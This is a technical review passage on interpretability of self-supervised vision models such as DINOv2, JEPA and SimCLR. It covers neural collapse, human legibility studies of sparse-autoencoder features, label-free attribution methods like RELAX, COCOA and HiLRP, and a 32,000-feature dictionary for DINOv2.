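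Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models across three convolutional architectures and seven datasets, and measured neural collapse on the training images. A vision transformer with 768-entry vectors can't reach the exact pattern on ImageNet, because 1,000 equally spaced points need 999 dimensions. Neural collapse is therefore better thought of as a limit that training with labels pushes a classifier towards than as a description of a typical supervised transformer.

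Self-supervised models separate classes differently. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, compare two measures of how much a pair of classes overlap. The usual measure adds up the variance of both classes in all directions and divides it by the squared distance between their means. The directional measure divides by the same squared distance but counts only one class's variance along the line joining the means. Suppose the cat and dog means are 10 units apart, and each class has a total variance of 400 but a variance of only 1 along that line. The usual measure is (400 + 400)/100 = 8, which suggests heavy overlap, while the directional measure is 1/100 = 0.01. A classifier that picks the nearest mean gets a cat wrong only if its vector lies at least 5 units, or five standard deviations, from the cat mean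 towards the dog mean. By Cantelli's inequality, that happens for at most 1 cat in 26, whatever the distribution.

Luthra and colleagues found that the directional measure falls sharply during self-supervised training, even when the usual one stays large. They saw this with contrastive methods, masked prediction and self-distillation, the family that includes DINO. This drop explains how a linear probe can recover ImageNet classes from a model whose classes do not form tight clusters. The remaining variance can also hold other properties. They prove that if a representation separates two unrelated, evenly balanced properties this cleanly, the two directions must be nearly perpendicular. On synthetic images that varied in shape, size, colour and pattern, self-supervised encoders placed these properties along roughly perpendicular directions. A self-supervised model may well hold more for an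 interpreter to find than a collapsed classifier does, but the interpreter has to know which directions to examine.

### Looking for categories in single dimensions

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, examined the simplest directions available, the individual entries of the vector. They compared DINOv2 with a supervised vision transformer of the same design, with 12 layers and 768-entry vectors. They ran 1,000 ImageNet validation images through both models and kept only the sign of each entry in the last layer's class token.

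They then looked for twelve broad groups, or superclasses, such as birds, vehicles and food, which together cover 379 of the images. If an entry is positive for 80% of cat images and 20% of all other images, its score for cats is (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.8. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A superclass counts as detected if at least one of the 768 entries scores above 0.70 for it.

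By this test, DINOv2 detects 9 of the 12 superclasses and the supervised model detects 11. Nalagatla and colleagues also combined 50 entries into an animal detector and measured how often it ranks a random animal image above a random image of something else. DINOv2 scored 0.831 and the supervised model 0.977. The table lists the three superclasses on which DINOv2 did better, then the three on which the supervised model led by the most.

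| Superclass | Images | Best entry in DINOv2 | Best entry in supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 18 | 0.819 | 0.808 |
| Furniture | 12 | 0.749 | 0.729 |
| Food | 46 | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| Dogs | 118 | 0.666 | 0.758 |
| Musical instruments | 20 | 0.721 | 0.802 |
| Vehicles | 33 | 0.667 | 0.737 |

Averaged over all twelve superclasses, the supervised model's lead is only 0.03. The exceptions are weak evidence too, because the groups are so small. If the signs were random, about five of the 768 entries would have the same sign on at least 11 of the 12 furniture images, and each would score about 0.71. Chance alone could therefore put furniture past the threshold. With 118 dog images, the best of 768 entries with random signs would score only about 0.58, so DINOv2's 0.666 is a real signal even though it fails the test. One layer earlier, all twelve superclasses passed in both models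 and also scored higher than random groups of images.

The large gap on animals also shrinks when the method can weight the entries. Logistic regression, a simple linear probe, scored 0.931 on DINOv2 and 0.978 on the supervised model. Copying the label of the image with the most similar pattern of signs was right 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 96% for the supervised model, against 60% for always guessing the larger group. DINOv2's vectors evidently contain most of the information, but single entries reflect it less cleanly. The geometry described in the previous section likely explains this. When most of the variance in a vector lies between classes, almost any entry will reflect the class, however training happened to rotate the vectors. In self-supervised models, much of the variance lies within classes, so an individual entry mixes the class with other things.

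Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective alone, but the training images differed too. The supervised model learned from ImageNet, with the same classes that make up the twelve superclasses, which gave it an advantage.

### Coarser labels, more human similarities

How finely labels divide images matters a good deal. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) made coarse labels from a trained network's vectors for the ImageNet images. They found the direction in which the vectors vary most and split the images into two classes at the median. Splitting again along the direction of next-greatest variation gives four classes, and a third split gives eight. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels.

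One comparison used a network trained to tell apart four coarse classes derived from AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The classes overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of AlexNet's vectors but occupied separate regions in a plot of the new network's vectors. The coarse labels had made the geometry more categorical, which Mehta and Bonner say is to be expected from this training.

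More surprisingly, a network trained on eight coarse classes matched human similarity judgments better than the same network trained on 1,000 classes. The judgments came from about 12,000 participants, who chose the odd one out of three pictured objects 4.7 million times in all. Their choices give a measure of how similar people find any two of 1,854 kinds of object. The eight-class network did better on 82% of the object kinds, and it also beat every pretrained model in the comparison, including DINO models and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Coarse labels also helped a vision transformer, though with only one training run per setting.

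Not every coarse division of the images works. When Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from raw pixel values, networks trained on them matched activity in visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. Eight handmade classes (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) worked, and training on them beat 1,000-class training on the similarity judgments. Classes derived from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, gave broadly similar results to classes derived from supervised networks. DINOv3 learned without labels, so human class names are not essential, and a broad, meaningful division of the images seems to be enough.

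A network could match human similarity judgments, for example by placing gorillas near monkeys, and still have individual features that people couldn't interpret.

### Asking people to read the features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested readability by showing people features from six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were foundation models, which are pretrained for general use: DINOv2, DINOv3, and two models trained on images with text, CLIP and SigLIP. All four are the same size as ViT-B.

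A flaw in earlier tests partly motivated Colin and colleagues. Participants in those tests saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images would activate it more. Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. Adjusting for these baselines reversed the two models' published order.

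For the new study, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model, with 7,680 features per model (3,840 for ViT-S). They picked one ImageNet image from each of 559 broad classes and trained a linear classifier on each model. For every image, they took the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, which gave about 6,000 different features in all. They recruited about 440 people online and collected more than 15,000 responses. The analysis uses 13,400 of these, from the 377 people who passed checks on attention and understanding.

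Each participant saw an image generated to activate a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The score for a click, called localizability, depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Suppose the average activation in that heatmap is at the 70th percentile because the feature is strong in one small area and weak elsewhere. A click on a pixel at the 70th percentile then scores 0.5, the chance level. A click at the 85th percentile, halfway from there to the top, scores 0.75, and a click on the strongest pixel scores 1. This puts compact and spread-out features on the same scale.

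Descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the active parts of the nine photographs. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The table gives the median scores, with localizability as a percentage. The last two columns come from a shorter companion paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* "Coarse match" is how often the model picks the same odd one out of three objects as people, where chance is 33%.

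| Model | Trained on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | ImageNet accuracy | Coarse match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 84.0% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
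| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 80.0% | 40.8% |

People did far better than chance on every model, so none is opaque. ViT-B beat all four foundation models on all three measures, but the evidence that supervised models in general do better is weaker. ViT-S is less than a point ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP on localizability, and it fell behind both when Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method. ViT-B still scored highest, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4.

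DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement, yet people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than in those of any other model (3.68 out of 5). Naming features by looking at the images that activate them most, as researchers commonly do with DINOv2, can therefore be misleading, because a feature that seems obvious can still be active somewhere unexpected in another photograph.

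### What goes with legibility

Colin and colleagues looked for model properties that correlate with these scores. ImageNet accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with localizability (−0.48) or plausibility (−0.60), and neither did performance on two other visual tasks.

Locality, the degree to which a feature's activity concentrates in a small area, did much better. They measured it on the heatmaps with the formula

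H = (√n − S/R) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of pixels, S is the sum of their values and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, the values (1, 0, 0, 0) give H = 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) give about 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes intuitive sense. A feature that is active only on beaks gives people something to point at, whereas one that is active over half the picture leaves them to guess what all those regions have in common.

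The correlations may be partly circular, because the heatmaps also determine the click scores and the parts of the photographs used to measure plausibility. The correlation is weakest for agreement, which is the safest check because it compares descriptions only with one another, although participants had still seen the heatmaps.

The other good predictor of legibility was how closely a model's coarse judgments matched people's, with correlations of about 0.85 on all three measures. A match on finer judgments, such as which of two similar images looks more like a third, did not predict legibility. This fits Mehta and Bonner's results, in which broad categories brought a network's similarities closer to people's. Nobody has yet tested with human readers whether training for locality or broad categories makes features more legible.

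With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so the lack of a significant link with accuracy is weak evidence that none exists. Most of the estimates for classification and segmentation were moderately negative, and one reached −0.77. There may or may not be a real trade-off between performance and legibility, but these data make it unlikely that legibility simply improves as models get better at visual tasks.

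### Are missing labels the cause?

The results for CLIP and SigLIP are evidence against the idea that a lack of labels explains the gap. Both models learned from images paired with human-written text, yet SigLIP did about as badly as DINOv2 on localizability and worse on plausibility.

DINOv3 scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, although neither uses labels. That gap is larger than ViT-B's lead over DINOv3. Colin and colleagues point out that DINOv3's training objective explicitly promotes local features. If that explains the improvement, changing a label-free objective can affect localizability as much as adding labels.

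The researchers propose that foundation-style pretraining is the common factor, and that it may produce "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people. This is speculation, and there are more ordinary explanations. The study chose features by their importance for ImageNet classes, which probably favours models trained to predict such classes. The foundation models also differ from the supervised ones in training data as well as objectives. A cleaner test would be to train the same architecture on the same images with and without labels, then repeat the human tasks. It should also include a JEPA and a masked autoencoder, since the study had neither.

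### Contrastive training with the labels put back

Experiments on contrastive training come closer to isolating the effect of labels, although they measure geometry and not human understanding. In contrastive training, a network receives two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar vectors while pushing away the vectors of other images. In a simple form, the loss for one image is

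−log [ exp(s) / Σ exp(s_k) ],

where s is the cosine similarity between its two versions and the sum runs over its similarities s_k to the other images. For a photograph of a dog, those other images include other dogs, so the loss pushes dogs apart from one another.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, consider a version of the contrastive loss that uses labels only to leave images of the same class out of the sum. With many classes, this removes very few terms. They prove that, for C classes of equal size, the labelled and unlabelled losses differ by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)), which is about 0.60 for ten classes and 0.007 for a thousand. The labelled loss is lowest when all images of a class map to one point and the classes are equally spaced, which are the main features of neural collapse.

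The theorem's limit holds for any division of the images into groups of that size, including a random one, so it doesn't show that contrastive training provides the benefits of labels without using them. The theorem alone can't explain why a network separates dogs from cats rather than one random group of photographs from another. Something else, such as the choice of crops or the design of the network, has to favour the groups that people recognise.

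Similar losses don't guarantee similar representations, so Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared the trained networks. They trained pairs of ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional network, from the same starting weights, with the same batches of images and the same alterations to them. They then computed the similarities among a set of images in each network and compared the two patterns using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when the patterns are identical. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the network trained without labels had a CKA of 0.87 with the one trained on the supervised loss that leaves out same-class images.

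The network trained without labels had a CKA of only 0.043 with one trained by ordinary supervised contrastive learning, which also uses labels to pull images of the same class together and so produces much tighter clusters. The ordinary supervised network classified 48.6% of test images correctly by picking the nearest class mean. The network without labels reached 40.6%, and the version that uses labels only to leave same-class images out of the set it pushes apart reached 40.8%. Contrastive training without labels therefore closely resembles a supervised version in which labels have very little effect. Labels had a large effect on the geometry when the loss used them to pull a class together.

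The resemblance grew with the number of classes and weakened when training went on much longer. Luthra and colleagues also proved limits on how far the representations can diverge, but in large training runs these limits are uninformative after the first few passes through the data. I-JEPA's prediction loss has no term that pushes different images apart, so neither the theorem nor the experiment applies to it directly.

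## Attribution when there is no class to explain

Attribution requires a single number to explain, but a self-supervised encoder outputs a vector with hundreds of entries. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that a user has no obvious way to choose which entry to explain, because none corresponds to a known quantity.

The usual solution is to attribute the similarity between the vector and a second one, and the methods differ mainly in their choice of second vector.

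### Comparing a representation with itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar use the representation under study as its own reference. They hold f(x) fixed and score any input x̃ by its inner product with it:

g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃).

The next step is to apply an ordinary attribution method to g at the original input x. Because g is an inner product with f(x), it weights each entry of the representation by that entry's size in f(x), so nobody has to choose a single entry to explain.

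Take a network with two inputs and two outputs, f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), and the input x = (1, 2). The representation is (3, 2), so the score is

3(x₁ + x₂) + 2x₂ = 3x₁ + 5x₂.

Compared with an input of zeros, the first input contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and the second contributes 5 × 2 = 10. The total, 13, is the squared length of the representation, 3² + 2². Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the contributions add up to this squared length for any network, up to a constant, if the attribution method is linear and its contributions add up to the score it explains. One such method is integrated gradients, which adds up the score's gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

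They also prove that rotating the representation doesn't change the attributions. If a 90-degree rotation turns the toy network into f(x) = (−x₂, x₁ + x₂), the representation becomes (−2, 3) and the score is still 3x₁ + 5x₂. The rotations that LeJEPA's loss leaves undetermined therefore don't affect the attributions. Stretching the representation can change them, however. Doubling the second output of the original network gives f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, 2x₂), with the representation (3, 4) and the score 3x₁ + 11x₂. The contributions become 3 and 22, even though the vector contains the same information and a linear probe could read it equally well.

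Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method by replacing the inputs it ranked highest and measuring how far the representation moved. They used three models: an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, another trained on heartbeat recordings, and SimCLR, a contrastive model, trained on small photographs. In all three, the representation moved much further than when they replaced random inputs. So the ranking reflects influence on the representation, but the test doesn't show which information the representation lost.

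### Finding the training examples that matter

Crabbé and van der Schaar's second tool identifies influential training examples instead of pixels. The simplest version weights each training example by the inverse of the distance between its representation and that of the image being explained. The most important examples are therefore the nearest neighbours, which a search engine built on the encoder would also retrieve.

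A related method, SimplEx, finds the weighted average of training representations closest to the one under study. In the toy network, the training inputs (2, 1) and (0, 3) have the representations (3, 1) and (3, 3). Both are at distance 1 from (3, 2), so they are equally important as neighbours, and SimplEx can reproduce (3, 2) exactly by weighting them equally.

A nearby training example may have had no effect on how the model represents the new image. Influence functions address this by using gradients to estimate how leaving an example out of training would change the loss on the new image. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt them by using the model's own label-free loss and counting only changes to the encoder's weights. They see no obvious way to extend this to contrastive losses, which involve pairs of images. I-JEPA's loss for an image depends only on that image, so the method should in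 principle work for I-JEPA, although the moving target encoder complicates the calculation. LeJEPA's SIGReg penalty depends on a whole batch, so it poses much the same problem as a contrastive loss.

In these tests, the most important examples shared the new image's class far more often than the least important ones, and methods based on representations usually beat those based on the loss. But this test favours nearest neighbours, and an example could strongly affect the encoder without belonging to the same class.

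They also used both tools to compare four encoders for handwritten digits. One was trained to classify the digits, and the others were autoencoders trained respectively to reconstruct them, remove noise and fill in missing parts. The autoencoders' maps had correlations of 0.31 to 0.39 with one another and 0.32 to 0.44 with the classifier's. By this measure, training with labels changed the maps no more than switching between label-free tasks did. The correlations for important examples were much lower, at 0.10 to 0.12 among the autoencoders and 0.06 to 0.07 with the classifier. The comparison didn't include pairs of encoders trained on the same task, so some of the disagreement may come from chance differences between training runs.

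### Hiding parts of the image

RELAX, a method by Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, also compares a representation with itself, but it hides parts of the image instead of using gradients. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random 7 × 7 grid of visible and hidden cells, and enlarge it into a smooth mask the size of the image.
2. Encode the masked image and compute the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the full image.
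3. Repeat this with 3,000 masks. A pixel's importance is the average similarity, with more weight on the masks that left the pixel visible.

In the toy example, keeping only the first input gives the vector (1, 0), whose cosine similarity to (3, 2) is 0.83. Keeping only the second gives (2, 2), with a similarity of 0.98, and keeping both gives 1. Averaging over the cases that keep a given input gives 0.92 for the first input and 0.99 for the second. The ranking is the same as before, but the gap is much smaller, and the scores don't add up to a meaningful total.

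Wickstrøm and colleagues state that 3,000 masks keep the error in a pixel's importance below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their formula for the number of masks needed is ln(2/δ)/(2t²), where t is the error and δ is the probability of exceeding it, which gives about 26,500 masks for these values. With 3,000 masks, the formula guarantees an error below 0.03 with the same probability, so small differences between pixels may be noise. RELAX does estimate its uncertainty from how much the similarity varies across masks, and a version called U-RELAX removes the uncertain pixels.

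The pointing game counts how often a map's highest point falls on an annotated object. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, RELAX scored 72.6% for a supervised encoder, 68.7% for SimCLR and 67.8% for SwAV, a self-supervised model that matches images to learned prototypes. The best gradient-based maps scored 67.1%, 60.1% and 60.0% for the same encoders. On a second collection, COCO, the supervised encoder's lead shrank to less than two points. In a small study, 13 people chose their preferred map for each of ten images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, U-RELAX 29, and three gradient methods 21 between them. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered objects to maps that traced edges, so they were judging how a good map should look rather than what the encoder used.

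A high score in the pointing game, too, is poor evidence that a map has found what the representation depends on, because a method that doesn't measure influence can outscore one that does. LaFAM (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) averages the activations in a convolutional network's last convolutional layer over all 2,048 channels and enlarges the resulting 7 × 7 grid to the size of the image. It doesn't measure whether changing a pixel changes the representation. Yet on VOC images with one kind of object, it scored 94.7% for SimCLR and 93.6% for SwAV, while RELAX scored 91.6% and 82.7%. LaFAM is still useful for finding the main object with little computation, since it needs only one pass through the network.

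Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and reached a similar conclusion about class scores. A comparison with exact outlines showed that the best scores against bounding boxes largely reflected how easy the boxes are to hit. They also found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to vision transformers. The RELAX and LaFAM results all come from convolutional networks, so they may not hold for DINOv2 or a JEPA.

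### Choosing a corpus and a foil

Comparing an image with itself can reveal only what keeps its representation the same. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose the comparison. The user gives their method, COCOA, a corpus, such as a set of cat photographs, and a foil, such as a set of random photographs. The score is the image's average cosine similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil, and any standard attribution method can then divide that score among the pixels.

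If the corpus in the toy example has the representation (1, 0), and we use plain inner products for simplicity, the score is x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs contribute 1 and 2. Adding a foil with the representation (0, 1) changes the score to (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = x₁, and the contributions become 1 and 0. The second input received 10 of the 13 points when the reference was the image itself, and now it receives none, although the network and the input are the same.

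Lin and colleagues tested the method by restoring a blurred image's pixels in order of importance (insertion), or by blurring the original's pixels in that order (deletion). At each step, a linear probe gave the probability of the corpus class. A good map produces a high average probability for insertion and a low one for deletion. The table gives the results for SimSiam, a self-supervised model that, like a JEPA, is not contrastive. Every row except the random order uses random masks.

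| Order of pixels | Insertion, same class | Deletion, same class | Insertion, other class | Deletion, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| RELAX | 0.630 | 0.283 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| Corpus without foil | 0.588 | 0.314 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| COCOA | 0.663 | 0.256 | 0.107 | 0.031 |

RELAX does nearly as well as COCOA when the image belongs to the corpus class, but worse than a random order when it doesn't, for instance when the user wants to know what in a dog photograph resembles cats. This is expected, because the pixels that keep a dog photograph's representation the same are often those that distinguish it from a cat. The differences were very small for SimCLR on ImageNet, where no method raised the average probability of the other class above 0.2%.

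COCOA still requires a little labelling, since someone has to choose the cat photographs. Lin and colleagues found that a single corpus image can be enough and that using more than 20 makes little difference. With CLIP, a caption can replace the images, and the researchers used captions to locate a bee rather than the flower in the same picture. A JEPA has no text encoder, so its corpus must be images or video.

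A more serious limitation, which the COCOA paper acknowledges, is that COCOA can't explain similarity to a corpus the model has learned nothing about. In that case, the formula still gives a number and the attribution method produces a map. A user should therefore first check, perhaps with a linear probe, that the representation distinguishes the corpus from the foil.

### Comparing two views of one image

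The reference can also come from the training objective. For models that learn by matching views of an image, the similarity between two views is close to what training optimized. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this similarity to the pixels of one view, using its mirror image as the other.

Hierarchical layer-wise relevance propagation (HiLRP) starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The total should stay the same from layer to layer. The method reduces the operations in most current vision transformers to four types, each with its own rule. In attention, for example, it treats the attention weights as constants and passes the whole share to the vectors they multiply.

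In the toy example, the mirror image of (1, 2) is (2, 1), whose representation is (3, 1). The cosine similarity of (3, 2) and (3, 1) is their inner product, 11, divided by the product of their lengths, √13 × √10 ≈ 11.40, or about 0.96. If we hold the mirror image's representation fixed, the inner product is 3(x₁ + x₂) + x₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂, so the two inputs contribute 3 and 8. Dividing both by 11.40 gives 0.26 and 0.70, which add up to the similarity.

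This calculation treats the denominator as a constant, although the length of f(x) depends on the input. If the gradient includes the denominator, multiplying the gradient by the input gives contributions of +0.04 and −0.04. These must sum to zero because doubling both inputs doubles the length of f(x) without changing its direction, and cosine similarity depends only on direction. HiLRP avoids this by detaching the denominator, which means computing its value but ignoring its gradient.

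Detaching the length makes the total meaningful again, but it also changes what the attribution measures. When the length can vary, the second input's contribution is slightly negative, because raising it turns (3, 2) away from (3, 1). With the length fixed, the same input gets most of the credit for the similarity. Both results are valid, but a reader can't tell from the map alone whether the length was fixed.

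Most of the evaluation concerns class scores. On five transformer designs, the contributions that reached the pixels added up to between 13% and 77% of the score, although the rules for the network's internal operations preserve the total almost exactly. Nishankar and colleagues also compared the maps with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each segment of an image in many different orders. The rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.53 for three models, on 50 images each. Grad-CAM, a standard method for class scores, had about the same correlation on two of the models but only 0.08 on the third.

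I-JEPA and DINOv2 use plain vision transformers, and HiLRP did less well on a plain ViT-B. The point it scored highest fell on the object in 70% of images, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM and 61% for a random point. These figures are weak evidence, since a fixed blob in the centre of the image scored better than every attribution method on two other measures of localization.

The label-free test used 30 images and six ViT-B models with different pretraining. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the training objective, rather than the architecture, determines which parts of an image a model relies on. But all six models had the same basic architecture, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters more. The score also suits some models better than others. I-JEPA learns to predict hidden patches rather than match mirror images, so its prediction error would be a more natural target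 for attribution.

### What a bright region can establish

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) make the most convincing use of these methods in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They looked for similarities that were correct for the wrong reasons, using BiLRP, which divides the similarity of two images among pairs of parts, one from each image. In the toy example, BiLRP splits the first input's contribution of 3 to the inner product into 2 from its pairing with the mirror image's first input and 1 from its pairing with the second. It splits the second input's contribution of 8 into 4 from each pairing.

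PubMedCLIP is an encoder for medical images. In the published examples, which are pairs of COVID-19 chest X-rays, BiLRP attributed the similarity between the images to text printed on both. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but on the more varied of the two data sources it wrongly flagged 40% of the cases without COVID-19 as positive.

The maps suggested that SimCLR and another label-free model, Barlow Twins, matched photographs of fish by the people in them. In a separate experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues took classifiers built on these models and tested them only on photographs that contained people, with the classes rebalanced. Accuracy in telling 16 kinds of fish apart fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins, which supported the inference from the maps.

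Attributing a similarity is most useful when a system acts on that similarity. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies RELAX to a system that finds similar CT scans of the liver. RELAX can indicate which regions shape a scan's representation, but a doctor who wanted to know why the system returned a particular scan would need a method that uses that scan as the reference. V-JEPA 2's robot planner also acts on a similarity, measured as the distance between a predicted outcome and the goal picture. Attributing that distance could help an engineer tell whether the planner was responding, for example, to a cup or to the table behind it.

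Knowing where the evidence was located was nearly enough to diagnose the X-ray problem, because printed text is not a symptom. Location is often less informative. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined autoencoders designed so that each entry of the representation tracks one property of a simple shape, such as its position or size. They expected stronger pressure to separate the properties to make the entries' attribution maps more distinct. For these shapes the maps became more alike (a rank correlation of 0.43 between the pressure and the maps' similarity), and for handwritten digits they became only slightly more distinct (−0.15). Their explanation is that a network can work out both a shape's position and its size from its edges, so entries with different meanings can have the same map.

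When a video model's attribution map is bright over a moving ball, the representation might contain the ball's position, speed, colour or all three, and the map would look much the same in each case. To find out which it contains, a researcher has to vary one property at a time or train a probe for each.

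## A dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2

Finding out what a representation contains, and not only which parts of the image it depends on, requires a way to break it into components, such as a sparse autoencoder. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one in *Into the Rabbit Hull* to build a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2. They studied the features' geometry and concluded that the usual assumption behind such dictionaries is probably too simple.

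### Building the dictionary

The base-size DINOv2 model turns an image into 261 tokens of 768 numbers each. Of these, 256 correspond to patches, one is the class token, and four are registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and can hold information about the whole image.

The autoencoder's encoder is a single layer. It gives each token a score for every feature, keeps the highest scores (an average of eight per token) and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's vector in the dictionary and adds the results. In symbols, A ≈ ZD, where A contains the tokens, Z the scores and D the 32,000 feature vectors. Suppose tokens had only two entries and the dictionary had three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The token (2.6, 0.8) is twice the first feature plus the third, so its scores are (2, 0, 1).

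Training reduces the squared difference between the tokens and their reconstructions. Each token is its own target, so training needs no labels. After 50 passes through the ImageNet training data, the reconstructions captured more than 88% of the variance in the tokens. The remaining variance may include information that matters to DINOv2 or to systems that use it.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders often learn different features when retrained on the same data. To reduce this, Fel and colleagues required every feature vector to be a weighted average of 128,000 typical tokens, which they found by clustering. This keeps the features close to vectors that DINOv2 produces.

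The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions because each feature has a direction nearly perpendicular to the others and only a few are active at a time. A 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues used a numerical search to find 32,000 directions in which no pair had a cosine above 0.066 in magnitude, so every pair was within four degrees of perpendicular.

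### Which features a task uses

Nobody can inspect 32,000 features one by one, so Fel and colleagues ranked them by their contribution to three tasks: classifying images, dividing images into objects (segmentation), and estimating how far away things are (depth). Each task has a linear head, which multiplies DINOv2's tokens by a table of weights W. Because a token is approximately a sum of features, the head's output is too:

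AWᵀ ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ).

Each entry of DWᵀ is how much one unit of a feature adds to one of the head's outputs. Multiplying this by the feature's average score gives the feature's importance to that output. For example, a feature for rabbit ears might add 4 to the "rabbit" output per unit and have an average score of 0.05 across all tokens, for an importance of 0.2. A feature that adds 1 per unit but has an average score of 0.3 is more important, at 0.3. For a linear head, this measure is proportional to the results of several standard attribution methods, including integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

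The dictionary is learned from unlabelled images, but this step reintroduces labels because W is trained on class names, object outlines or measured distances. The ranking therefore identifies features that are useful for a task people defined, which may differ from those that matter for DINOv2's own training objective. A feature can also rank highly for "rabbit" without helping to distinguish rabbits from other things, if it adds equally to the scores of all other classes.

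The classification head used a larger share of the dictionary than the other two, probably because it has more outputs. Within each task, the 100 most important features resembled one another more than randomly chosen features did. Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 has specialized regions for different tasks. Some of the resemblance probably comes from how the features were selected, though, since features that align with the same few rows of W are likely to align with one another.

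### "Elsewhere" features, edges and depth

For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features is active across most of the image but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call such features "Elsewhere" features. Someone looking at a heatmap of one might conclude that the classifier recognizes rabbits by the grass around them.

To check, they used random masks much as RELAX does, with 8,000 runs per explanation, but measured the feature's activity instead of the similarity between representations. The activity depended mainly on the rabbit and vanished when they removed it, so the feature is active on the grass because there is a rabbit nearby.

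Fel and colleagues describe this as a learned negation, meaning roughly "the object exists, but not here". Part of it may happen simply because attention carries class information from patch to patch. Vilas and colleagues found that background patches in supervised transformers also score highly for the object's class. Attention would explain why a patch of grass contains information about a rabbit, but not why DINOv2 has separate features for patches on and off the animal. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence out helps when something partly hides the object, which is plausible but untested. They report the pattern for a wide range of classes but don't count them.

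A map of where a feature is active can therefore be a poor guide to what makes it active. This may be one reason people found it hard to predict where DINOv2's features would be active in a new photograph.

For segmentation, the 50 most important features were all active along edges, such as the outlines of animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. Their vectors also formed a tight cluster in the dictionary.

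For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and measured how the 100 most relevant features responded. They identified three families:

- Perspective features respond to converging lines. Warping the image affected them, as did a filter that emphasizes geometric patterns.
- Shadow features respond to soft changes in lighting and to cast shadows. They were most sensitive to a filter that suppresses shadows.
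- Texture features respond to abrupt changes in fine detail, such as the boundary between a sharp foreground and a blurred background. Blurring the image affected them most.

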